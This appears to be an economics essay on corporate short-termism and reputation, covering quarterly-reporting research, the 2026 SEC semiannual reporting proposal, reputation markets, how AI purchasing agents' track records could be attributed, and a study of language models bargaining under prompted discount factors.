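If the stock market causes the pressure, companies without listed shares should face less of it. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) used accounting data to compare unlisted American companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industry. The unlisted companies invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Unlisted companies also responded more strongly when investment opportunities improved. The differences were largest in industries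 where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts for companies with a high α₀.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, used US corporate tax returns, which cover the full range of companies. After weighting listed and unlisted companies to make them comparable, they found that listed companies invest more, especially in research. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after listing and away from it after delisting. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied more than 70,000 natural gas projects and found that unlisted producers responded less to changes in the gas price than listed ones.

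Access to capital probably explains part of the disagreement. A listed company can raise capital by selling shares, which helps it invest, but it also faces pressure over its earnings, which may hold back investment. Comparing listed with unlisted companies measures only the combined effect, which may differ between a small manufacturer and a gas producer. The overall gap that Asker and colleagues found deserves little weight after the tax-return study, but their result on earnings-sensitive industries is harder to explain away.

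### The sceptics' case

Two scholars have argued that the economy as a whole shows little sign of the damage. Mark Roe, a law professor, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that if stock markets were causing American companies to underinvest, investment should have fallen further in the United States than in rich countries where stock markets matter less. It did not. Capital spending weakened across rich countries after the financial crisis of 2008, and American research spending rose. Roe points out that large companies also borrowed heavily at low interest rates over the same years and kept plenty of cash to invest, even as they handed cash to shareholders by buying back shares, a practice critics often complain about. Like Jensen, he cites technology companies that investors valued highly long before they made large profits.

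Critics were already accusing American companies of neglecting the future around 1980, as the economist Steven Kaplan observes in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). If they had been right, he argues, decades of neglect should have led to poor profits by now, but corporate profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Investors should also have expected bad years ahead and paid low prices relative to current earnings, but they did not. And if listed companies had passed up good long-term projects, venture capital funds, which back young companies for years, should have earned consistently high returns from them, but their returns have been good in some periods and poor in others.

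The strongest claims about short-termism, such as that quarterly reporting has crippled American business, are hard to believe when profits, research and valuations all rose under that system. But higher profits are weaker evidence than they seem, because profits can rise when competition weakens, even while companies invest too little. A manager who approves only projects that return 33% will also show a high return on invested capital, because the average excludes the rejected projects that would have earned 15%.

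National figures are also too coarse to detect a loss of the size Terry estimates. If growth is 0.05 percentage points lower each year, the economy is about 1.5% smaller after thirty years. That is a lot of money, but no one could separate it from the effects of recessions, tax changes and new technology over the same period. Terry's result is therefore compatible with everything Roe and Kaplan report. So is the work on vesting, which compares quarters by how much equity is about to be sold and does not estimate effects on the whole economy. The survey answers are compatible too, because most executives had small sacrifices in mind.

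Some harms would not appear in national totals. If the coffee-machine maker cancels its contract, another company may buy the pumps, and total output hardly changes, but the supplier has still learned not to trust the original buyer. Similarly, a competitor may take up a research project that one company drops. The studies of individual companies are more useful than national totals for judging whether a particular company will keep its word.

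### What the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), file S7-2026-15, proposes letting a company replace its three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q with one six-month report on a new Form 10-S. The company would still file an annual report. The six-month report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one, and an outside accountant would still review the figures. According to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026), a company would choose once a year by ticking a box, could not change its choice during the year, and would stay on quarterly reports if it left the box blank.

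The SEC gives three main reasons for the rule in its economic analysis, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Semiannual Reporting S7-2026-15* (2026), a letter opposing the rule. The first is that compulsory quarterly reports push managers towards short-term results at the expense of investment. The second is that investors would lose little, because companies would still announce major events and could still publish quarterly earnings. The third is that companies would save money, which might persuade more of them to list their shares. The SEC put the saving at $198,000 a year for each company that switches, according to XBRL US (2026), a group that promotes standard formats for financial data.

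In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins presented the proposal as part of a campaign to make companies want to go public and stay public. He talked about flexibility and cost but did not mention short-termism. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that supporters include President Trump, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, did make the argument about short-termism. Drug companies add that their work takes years and that their investors watch clinical trials more closely than quarterly profit, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

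According to a footnote in Atkins's statement, the rule would not affect earnings calls or earnings releases, whose frequency companies already choose. This weakens the case that the rule would lengthen managers' horizons. Analysts forecast the earnings that companies announce, and companies usually announce them before the formal filing. A company that switched to Form 10-S but kept announcing quarterly earnings would still have a quarterly target. It would save on paperwork, but its managers would have the same reason as before to cut maintenance in the last weeks of a quarter.

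The SEC had received more than 220,000 comments on the proposal by early August. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, used language models to classify them and found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Classification errors can hardly explain such a lopsided result, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the position of 132 out of 137 letters in an early check described in Zach (2026), *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker*. However, the figure does not measure public opinion, because the writers chose to comment and many did so as part of organised campaigns. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) notes that only 43% of respondents opposed less frequent reports when the SEC asked a similar question in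 2018.

A CFA Institute survey of 2,500 investment professionals, completed before the proposal came out, is a better guide to informed opinion. Almazora reports that 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones and that about 70% opposed letting companies choose. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the opponents' campaign Keep It Quarterly, reports that Atkins said the letters reflected a misunderstanding of the proposal. Some letter-writers may have missed that the change is optional, but the professionals answered a question about that option, and more of them opposed it than opposed a uniform change.

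In the same survey, 85% of respondents said managers' incentives and pay influence long-term decisions significantly more than a 90-day change in reporting does (CFA Institute, 2026). Investors benefit from frequent reports, so one would expect this answer. But the vesting studies support it, because conduct in those studies changed with executives' pay while the reporting schedule stayed fixed.

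Academics have mostly been critical as well. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of law professors, described the option as better than abolishing quarterly reports but worse than leaving them alone. On November 24, four Wharton professors, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert, concluded that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026). However, Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News* describes a comment letter from scholars who favour letting companies choose, as long as the rules against giving some investors information before others stay in force.

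The rule was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists staff meetings on November 19 and 24 with law firms and with the Council of Institutional Investors, which opposes the rule. Sarah McVay, an accounting professor at the University of Washington, told reporters in the summer that she expected the SEC to go ahead despite the letters. Daniel Brinks, a forensic accountant who used to work in SEC enforcement, thought that if it did, the one-sided response would make a court challenge more likely.

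### What happened when reporting changed before

The best historical evidence for the SEC's argument comes from 1950 to 1970, when American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. Companies switched at different times, so *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) could compare the change in investment at companies that had just switched with the change over the same years at companies that had not. Investment in fixed assets fell substantially after a switch to more frequent reports.

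The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation interprets the result differently. It argues that more frequent reports let investors watch managers more closely and stop them from pursuing growth for their own benefit, so the fall in investment did not hurt owners. This is possible, and earnings targets restrain managers in a similar way in Terry's model. But Kraft and colleagues considered this explanation and concluded that short-sighted management fits their results better. To support its interpretation, the Committee cites a later study by Hillegeist and colleagues (2026), who found that more frequent reports make share prices more informative, that managers use this information to invest better, and that profitability is higher for up to five years afterwards.

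The Committee also says Stein showed that short-termism does not come from the frequency of reports. His model cannot show this, because the time between reports never varies in it. The model does attribute short-termism to managers' concern for the current share price, which half-yearly reports would not remove. Gigler and colleagues (2014) built a model in which the frequency varies, and found that more frequent reports can make managers too short-sighted. The Committee objects that this is only theory and leaves out analysts and activist investors who might restrain such managers. But analysts seem unlikely to restrain them, since executives say they cut spending to meet analysts' forecasts.

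Britain required listed companies to publish interim statements between their half-yearly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) found no significant effect on investment when the requirement came in, and no significant rise in capital or research spending among companies that stopped publishing the statements after 2014. Few companies stopped in the first years. Fortune (2026) reports that Rajgopal, who also worked on the 2005 survey of executives, is accordingly sceptical of the SEC's proposal.

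The British result is a better guide to what would happen now, since it is recent and includes a removal. But it is an imperfect test of the American proposal, because most of the British statements were descriptive and gave few figures. They put less pressure on managers than full quarterly accounts do, so there was less to remove. The companies that stopped had also chosen to, and may have been those that felt the least pressure. In the 1950s, investors in American companies knew little between reports, whereas a modern company that stops filing quarterly accounts still faces analysts, data vendors and its own earnings calls.

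Evidence from the rest of Europe is similarly mixed. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that managers in the European Union made more decisions aimed at meeting earnings targets after quarterly reports became compulsory. The Committee replies that the study did not show lasting harm to the companies. Fu, Kraft and Zhang linked more frequent reports to a lower cost of raising capital in a 2012 study, and to fewer and weaker patents in a 2020 study.

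Less frequent reports seem to harm most investors, but only modestly. Stoumbos (2023), whom the Committee cites, estimates that moving from half-yearly to quarterly reports narrows the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share by 1.6%, or less than a fifth of a cent on a ten-cent gap. Less frequent reports may also make prices more erratic. Arif and De George (2020) found that the shares of companies reporting half-yearly react almost twice as strongly when a similar company announces its earnings, and that part of the movement later reverses. This suggests that investors who have little news overreact to the news they get.

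Three extra months would make almost no difference to the pump promise. Suppose the rule worked as its supporters hope, and a manager with a hard horizon at the end of the quarter now looked ahead to the end of the half-year. The losses that count would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, against a gain of 5. The manager would switch from breaking the promise to keeping it only if the loss ran at between 10 and 20 a year, so that it reached 5 within six months but not within three. Breaches that costly do occur, for example when a shop's only supplier stops delivering.

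### Spending that protects a reputation

Most of these studies measure investment, and a company can invest heavily while treating its partners badly. The Committee also relies on investment when it argues that quarterly reports cannot be holding companies back, because large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure while reporting every quarter. But accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company uses it, so building one takes little from this quarter's profit, and investors can see it and value it. When a purchasing department spends time sorting out a supplier's complaint, the full cost counts against this quarter's profit, and investors can't see or value the work.

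The spending most like an investment in reputation therefore reduces profit at once, is hardly visible to outsiders, and pays off through what customers, suppliers or staff come to expect. Customer service, maintenance, warranty repairs and care over product quality all fit this description. Advertising fits less well because investors can see it. Research spending reduces profit at once under American accounting rules, but it mostly creates products and does little to build trust. Researchers study it anyway because companies report it on a separate line, while they include customer service in general overheads.

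The 2005 survey comes closest to measuring these budgets. Four in five executives said they would cut spending on things like maintenance, research and advertising, but the question grouped these together, so the number who had maintenance in mind is unknown. The answer still shows that many executives consider such spending open to cuts when a quarter is going badly. A manager who thinks this way might well tell a purchasing agent to find savings of 5 before the quarter closes, and an agent that follows the instruction would cancel the pump contract.

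Two studies of how companies treat employees come closer to showing broken promises. *Financial Misconduct and Employee Mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) found that wage theft, an employer's failure to pay legally owed wages, was more common when companies had just met or narrowly beaten their earnings targets. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher workplace injury rates at companies that had just met analysts' forecasts than at those that had missed or comfortably beaten them. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

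Neither study proves that the target caused the harm, since a badly run company may underpay its staff and also narrowly beat its forecasts. Companies may also treat suppliers better than employees, because a supplier can demand cash in advance, while employees often have less power to respond. Purchasing records would allow a closer test. If earnings pressure leads companies to break promises to suppliers, cancellations should cluster in the last weeks of a quarter, mainly at companies on course to miss the forecast narrowly, and should be more frequent when the chief executive's shares are about to vest.

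## Reputation when a seller or firm has little time left

Companies seldom publish their purchasing records, but online marketplaces such as eBay publish buyers' ratings of sellers. A seller who is about to leave the site has little further use for good ratings. If a short horizon makes people treat their partners worse, a seller's last buyers should have more to complain about than earlier ones did.

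### eBay sellers before they leave

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, assembled the rating histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Just before leaving eBay, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

Comparing sellers' last ratings with their own lifetime averages rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that careless sellers leave and careful ones stay. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, but a seller who had always been careless would have a poor lifetime average too, so the last ratings would not stand out.

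It is harder to rule out that the complaints drove the sellers away. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, a rate that cuts sales by a third in five weeks. Illness could also cause both late parcels and a closed shop. A cleaner test would use sellers who had to leave on a date unrelated to their sales, for example because eBay had banned their type of product.

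After the first negative rating, further ones arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu attribute the faster arrival to sellers making less effort. A seller whose record is already spoilt has less to protect. In terms of the pump promise, *L* has shrunk, so the seller acts as if the horizon were shorter, although it hasn't changed. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller others have already criticised.

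The timing of the complaints matters because patient sellers sometimes cheat too. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, models a seller who is always tempted to cut corners and whose cost of careful work is unknown to buyers. If buyers gain as much from careful work as they lose from careless work, they buy as long as they expect careful work at least half the time. In the outcomes best for the seller, a seller whose costs are neither the highest nor the lowest works carefully about half the time in the long run, letting its reputation fall and then rebuilding it. A bad month is therefore poor evidence of a short horizon if it comes in the middle of a seller's career, and better evidence if it comes at the end, when the seller has no time left to rebuild.

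### Companies short of cash

A company can also lose interest in the future without planning to leave. Suppose the coffee-machine maker has borrowed heavily, and each year there is a chance *q* that it fails and its lenders take everything. Its shareholders bear the yearly loss only while the company survives, so its present value to them falls from *L*/*r* to

(1 − *q*)*L* / (*r* + *q*).

With *r* at 10% and *L* at 1, this equals 5 when *q* is 8.3%, or about one in twelve. Even patient owners would therefore cancel the pump contract if the yearly chance of failure were higher than that.

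Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, reach a similar conclusion about quality. In their model, debt can make a company's promise of high quality less credible and so lower the company's value, but it can have the opposite effect if the company's assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. One plausible reason is that an owner who could close the business and sell its assets has little need for a good reputation. If lenders would take most of the proceeds, the owner has more reason to stay in business and keep customers' trust.

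Lenders may also take part of what the company gains by cheating. *Product Market Efficiency* models a company that can secretly switch to low quality, which saves money now and harms its reputation later. If the company relies on short-term outside finance, most of the immediate gain goes to outside investors, so the switch is less tempting. If lenders took 3 of the 5 that the coffee-machine maker saves by cancelling, the owners would keep the promise until the yearly chance of failure reached about 27%.

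Evidence from supermarkets favours the more pessimistic theory. In *Running on Empty*, Matsa (2011) measured quality by whether goods were on the shelf. He compared supermarkets' debts with records kept by US government employees, who visit shops every month to collect prices for the consumer price index and record when an item is out of stock. Heavy borrowing made stores run out of items 8–9% more often, according to *Missing in Aisle 5*, an article in Kellogg Insight, published by Matsa's business school. At that rate, a store that used to lack 50 of every 1,000 items would lack about 54.

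Few shoppers would quickly notice a store running out of products more often, which is part of the temptation to let it happen. Matsa told Kellogg Insight that shoppers are merely annoyed when a brand of peanut butter is missing once, but start to think about going elsewhere if they can't find it almost 10% of the time.

The article's main example is the supermarket chain Safeway, which took out several loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. The cut saved $19 million a year and, by Matsa's estimate, reduced long-run profits by about $68 million. These figures show a net loss only if the $68 million is the later cost of a single year of lower inventory, because saving $19 million every year would make up for a one-off loss of $68 million within four years. Matsa seems to mean the cost of a single year, since he says that the cut was unprofitable in the long run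 even if fewer than one customer in 100,000 switched stores.

Evidence from airlines helps separate the effects of having little cash from those of having little time. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that US airlines' service got worse during financial distress, on measures such as mishandled baggage, and then improved once they entered bankruptcy. An airline in bankruptcy is hardly further from closing than it was in distress, but US law lets it suspend most payments to its old creditors while it reorganises. The improvement therefore suggests that the shortage of cash caused much of the decline in service. It could also mean that airlines under court protection expected to survive and wanted to win back passengers.

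Heavy borrowing does not always make companies neglect their customers. *Barbarians at the Store* (2019) studied makers of consumer goods after private equity buyouts, in which a fund buys a company largely with borrowed money. Compared with similar companies, these manufacturers increased the variety of their products by 11% and reached 25% more stores and 10% more retail chains. Variety is not the same as quality, and a buyout brings new managers as well as debt, so the study does not contradict Matsa's. Another difference is that private equity funds usually plan to sell a company within a few years, and a buyer will pay more if the company's customers are loyal. The fund therefore has a reason to treat customers well even though it will soon leave.

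### Selling a good name

The strongest reply to the claim that people behave badly near the end is that they may be able to sell their firm. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, treats a firm as a name that can outlast all its owners. In his model, a customer decides whether to trust a seller. If the customer doesn't, neither gains anything. If the seller honours the trust, each gains 1, and if the seller abuses it, the seller gains 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who plays only once will abuse the trust, so the customer stays away, but one who plays for ever will honour it if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

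Now suppose that each seller lasts for only one period but can buy a name at the start for a price *p* and sell it at the end. The name sells for *p* again unless someone has abused it, which makes it worthless. A seller who honours the trust ends up with −*p* + 1 + *p* = 1, and one who abuses it ends up with 2 − *p*. Honouring the trust is at least as good if *p* is at least 1 (the extra gain from abuse), so the condition no longer depends on the seller's patience.

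A company name that can be sold protects the pump contract in the same way. An owner who is leaving the coffee-machine maker tomorrow and has nothing to sell cancels the contract and takes the 5. But if a buyer would pay 10 for the company's name with its reputation intact, and nothing if its reputation were damaged, the owner keeps the promise.

The name can sell for 10 even if each buyer plans to keep it only briefly. Suppose each buyer keeps the name for one year, avoids the loss of 1 and then resells at the same price. At a discount rate of 10%, the name is worth *p* = (1 + *p*)/1.10, which gives *p* = 10, the same as its value to a permanent owner. If all the buyers discount at 25%, the price is 4 and the departing owner cancels. Whether the owner keeps the promise therefore depends on the buyers' patience or, if several compete for the name, on the patience of whoever values it most.

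Each owner has to expect that someone else will buy the name. A 10% chance each year that the name becomes unsaleable cuts its price from 10 to 5, at which point the pump promise only just holds. Kreps's game also has an outcome in which customers trust no names and nobody buys one. The game does not determine the price of a name, and a longer record of honest dealing adds nothing to its value.

Steven Tadelis dealt with both gaps by letting sellers differ, so that customers can learn something about a seller from a good record. In *What's in a Name* (Tadelis, 1999), there is always a market for names if customers can't see them change hands. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) shows that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

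Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, adds a choice of effort. Sellers work for two periods. Good sellers succeed with a fixed probability, while opportunistic ones succeed only if they make an effort they would rather avoid. Customers pay in advance, so an opportunistic seller about to retire would normally make no effort. But customers pay more to a seller whose name has a past success than to one with a new name, and this premium sets the price of a successful name. A retiring seller who succeeds collects the premium by selling the name, and a young one collects it by keeping the name, so both make the same effort.

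Trade also makes a good name less informative, because some holders bought it. Suppose that half of all sellers are good and succeed 80% of the time, that a success is worth 1 to a customer, and that opportunistic sellers make no effort. By the formulas in Tadelis's model, if names could not be sold, customers would pay 0.80 to a seller whose name has a past success and 0.30 to one with a new name. If names can be sold and both kinds of seller are equally likely to buy one, customers would pay 0.60 and 0.27. The premium for a successful name falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so young sellers have less reason to work hard, although retiring sellers have more.

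Other models are less favourable to the trade in names. In Marvel and Ye (2008), *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, successful firms receive the full value of their reputation when they sell, but earn smaller premiums while they operate, which leaves all firms worse off if they discount the future. Filipovich (2000) finds that trade in names need not improve quality and can make it worse. Theory therefore does not settle whether a market for names improves conduct overall. For the pump supplier, it matters more that a departing owner has something to lose, and Kreps and Tadelis seem right that the owner does, as long as somebody will pay for the name.

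### Conditions for a sale to protect the promise

The prospect of selling the name deters its owner from damaging it only if the buyer is likely enough to discover the damage. Suppose the owner gains 5 by cancelling a contract, and the buyer pays 10 for the name, or nothing if they discover the cancellation. With a 40% chance of discovery, cancelling reduces the expected price by only 4, so the owner still profits. The chance must be at least one half to remove that profit. Hidden damage creates the same problem for share prices, except that the buyer of a whole company can ask its suppliers before paying. Buyers who can't check will offer less for every name, including undamaged ones.

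The name must also be transferable. A surgeon's reputation depends on personal skill, so patients have no reason to trust whoever buys the name. Professional partnerships partly solve this. Bar-Isaac (2004) argues in *Something to Prove* that senior partners keep working hard because they can sell their share of the firm to juniors, whose abilities are still uncertain.

Keeping a change of ownership secret makes a firm's name easier to sell but leaves its trading partners exposed. In the working-paper version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public. A supplier would still like to know that a company has a new owner, especially since Tadelis finds no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. Open sales can work, as when a dentist sells a practice and most patients stay, but the buyer then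 has to win over customers who know about the change.

For reputation to discipline sellers, a bad name must be hard to replace. In Tadelis's model, sellers can change names freely, so those who fail take a new one and customers never see a failed name. The worst penalty is therefore starting again as a newcomer. Cabral and Hortacsu likewise suggest that eBay sellers with bad records may leave and return under a new identity.

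The remaining protection depends on how partners treat newcomers. Suppose pump suppliers impose the same extra cost of 1 a year on any unknown buyer, but drop it after two years of good conduct. A company that cancels and starts again under a new identity then loses only 1/1.10 + 1/1.21, or about 1.7, so cancelling is profitable. To prevent this, suppliers would have to keep the extra cost in place for eight years, or a new identity would have to cost about 3.3 on top of the two-year probation. Either measure would also burden honest newcomers.

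### Whose record an AI agent carries

A supplier that deals with an AI agent may see an account name, the model behind it, the deployer or the developer. Each can have its own track record, and a deployer can abandon some more easily than others.

The account is the easiest to abandon because a deployer can open another in minutes, or run several at once and use one of them for the cancellation. Good records are also easy to build. Cabral and Hortacsu describe how people on eBay could "buy" a reputation by collecting favourable ratings as buyers before they began to sell. An agent could do this unattended with thousands of tiny purchases, so a marketplace would have to give little weight to honesty in small transactions. A deployer can also change an agent's instructions or its underlying model without selling anything. Suppliers would see the same account and ratings, much like Tadelis's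 customers after a hidden sale.

A record attached to the model would usefully reveal habits that come from training, but it would do little to restrain the deployer. If a thousand similar companies use the model and suppliers charge all of them for one company's breach, that company bears a thousandth of the cost, and it can avoid even that by switching to another model. Developers also replace models often, so much of the record would describe software that nobody uses any more.

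The developer's name lasts longer than the deployer's and is much harder to replace, but suppliers can hardly judge a company with millions of customers by a single pump contract. They would learn about the developer from patterns across many deployers, and even then they might not know whether the developer's training or the deployers' instructions were to blame for the agents' bad behavior.

For an individual contract, the record should attach to the deployer, because the deployer saves the 5 and can change the instructions. This requires a reliable way to link an agent's account to a company, such as the registration scheme that Hadfield and Koh sketch. Registration alone would not be enough, since a company can set up a subsidiary, have its agent buy the pumps and close the subsidiary after the breach. The record would have to follow the people or parent company controlling the subsidiary,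 or the subsidiary would have to post a deposit that it loses if it cancels.

These remedies can conflict with the sale of a name. If a record follows the owner personally, the owner can't escape it by starting a new company, but also can't sell it on retirement. A record that stays with the business can be sold, which gives even a retiring owner a reason to protect it. Suppliers could reasonably want the company's record to pass to its buyer while the former owner remains answerable for past breaches.

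An owner who plans to sell also has to account for the sale in the agent's instructions. Agents with an announced end date may receive a goal that counts only the cash they hold when they stop. Suppose the owner of the coffee-machine maker plans to sell the business at the end of the year and tells the purchasing agent to save as much as it can by then. The agent cancels the pump contract, which saves 5 but loses the owner the 10 that a buyer would have paid for the firm's name.

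## A bargaining experiment with patience set in the prompt

An owner can use an agent's instructions to set its patience as well as its goals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a July 2026 study, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu wrote discount factors into the prompts of language models and had the models bargain with one another 9,840 times. The discount factors strongly affected who got the better deal.

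In the experiment, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate over a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, but the seller initially considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies an agent's profit by its discount factor, so a profit of 100 agreed in round three is worth 81 to an agent with a factor of 0.9 and 16 to one with a factor of 0.4. Both agents know both factors.

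The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They ranged from the old GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main experiment each model bargained 240 times against a copy of itself.

### Why the more patient side should get more

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two people who take turns making offers would divide a sum of money if both reasoned perfectly. The first proposer has to offer the other side at least what it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. Let *x* be the share that the first proposer keeps, *y* the share that the other side would keep when its turn came, and δ₁ and δ₂ their discount factors. Refusing brings the other side *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now, so *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Together these give

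*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Ray (2006) proves in *Binding Agreements I* that only one division is possible if neither side believes threats the other would not carry out.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%, a small advantage from going first. If the first proposer's factor is 0.4 and the other side's is 0.9, the first proposer's share falls to 0.1/0.64, or 16%. With the factors swapped, it is 94%. The two sides agree in the first round in all three cases, but the impatient side does badly because delay would hurt it more. Rubinstein also found that when each round costs a fixed sum instead, a first proposer with the lower cost gets everything.

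Private information complicates this, since a buyer with high demand can gain by pretending it is low. Liang and Xu therefore compared the models with a version of the theory by Feng, Lai and Lu that allows for this pretence.

### What the models did

The table shows the average share of the profit that went to the buyer.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share between models | Rounds to agreement |
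|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 2.8 |

Large differences in patience moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. A moderate cut in the buyer's discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.7, should have halved its share, but the share did not change. People also resist lopsided splits. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave human players unequal discount factors, found a bias towards refusing inequitable offers. The models may have learned the same bias from human writing, though the experiment on them cannot show where it came from.

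Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, the four factors in the calculation (patience, the model's capability, the level of demand and who proposes first) together explain only 15% of the total variation, with patience explaining 14%. The rest comes from differences between negotiations that the four factors do not capture.

The calculation also leaves out which company made the model, which had a large effect on the split. When models bargained against their own copies, buyers got 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A rough estimate from the published averages suggests that the developer would explain about 13% of the variation across all agreements and patience about 10%. Patience had the larger effect when the leading models of different companies bargained with each other.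 In those matchups, the buyer's share was 35 percentage points higher when the buyer was the patient side than when the seller was, while swapping which company's model did the buying changed it by 7 to 18 points. A deployer can therefore influence the split with one number in the prompt, but the choice of developer also affects it, and the deployer may not know which side that choice will favor.

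The researchers also ran 540 negotiations with every mention of discount factors and time pressure removed from the prompts, and compared them with the 540 in which both factors were 0.9. Total profit was almost the same, and the buyer's average share was 54% instead of 52%, a difference that could easily be chance. The main change was that negotiations took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. Liang and Xu conclude that the language of discounting mostly affects the pace of negotiation. This is consistent with patience having a strong effect on the split, because only unequal discount factors should shift it. Two equally patient agents have no advantage over each other, so removing equal factors should not change the split.

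If neither side loses anything by waiting, Rubinstein's theory allows any division, so something other than patience must have determined the split. Results still differed by developer, with buyers getting 40% with OpenAI's models, 49% with Google's and 73% with Alibaba's. An agent whose deployer writes nothing about patience still bargains in a particular way, probably because of its training.

### Economic and prompted patience

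When a person bargains, one discount factor describes both how much they lose from delay and how heavily they weigh delay when negotiating. When an AI agent bargains for a principal, these can differ. The principal's economic patience reflects how much the principal actually loses by waiting, and prompted patience is the discount factor the principal writes into the agent's instructions.

A round between AI agents takes seconds, while the delays that cost a company money come from human review, approvals and slow systems. If a round took a week, an owner who discounts at 25% a year would lose only about 0.4% of the profit's value, and it would take almost six months of delay to lose 10%. A true discount factor of 0.9 per round is therefore far too low for most pump contracts. It would suit a company whose factory stands idle until the parts arrive, or a deal with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing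 between rounds.

To test whether principals should tell their agents their true discount factor, the researchers set the factor in one side's prompt to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then calculated what the resulting deals were worth to a principal whose true factor was 0.9 or 0.7. Each side had 36 cells, one for each combination of nine models, two demand levels and two proposal orders.

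| Principal's true factor | Side | Cells where matching it was best | Models for which matching was best on average | Average gain from the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | 4 of 9 | 75 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | 9 of 9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | 4 of 9 | 41 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | 2 of 9 | 67 |

A typical contract between two good models brought the two sides about 1,500 in joint profit. The gains are somewhat overstated because they come from picking the best of three settings after seeing the results, with only 15 negotiations behind each setting in a cell, so some settings came out best by luck. By chance alone, the setting that matched the true factor would be best in 12 of 36 cells. Matching did clearly better than that at a true factor of 0.9, especially for sellers, but no better than chance at 0.7, which leaves little support for matching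 as a default. The choice of factor still mattered, since statistical tests rejected equal payoffs across the three settings for both sides and at both levels of true patience.

Misstating patience raised earnings most consistently for sellers who were actually impatient. When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. This fits the old advice to send a less desperate negotiator.

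The results for buyers are stranger, because with a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. One reason may be that, on the averages in the earlier table, a buyer with a factor of 0.7 got the same share as one with 0.9 and reached agreement sooner. Another may be mistakes. GPT-4o mini gained the most, 278, from a prompted factor of 0.7, and more than half of its agreements lost money for one side when both factors were 0.9. But GPT-5 mini made no such mistakes and still gained 234. A deployer would have to test its own model to know which factor to put in the prompt.

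### Sending a more patient delegate

Economists studied delegates whose preferences differ from their principals' long before AI agents existed. They call this strategic delegation and usually trace it to Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining tactics in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and later writing. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* states the core idea that a player who has an agent play the game under irreversible instructions is committed to those instructions.

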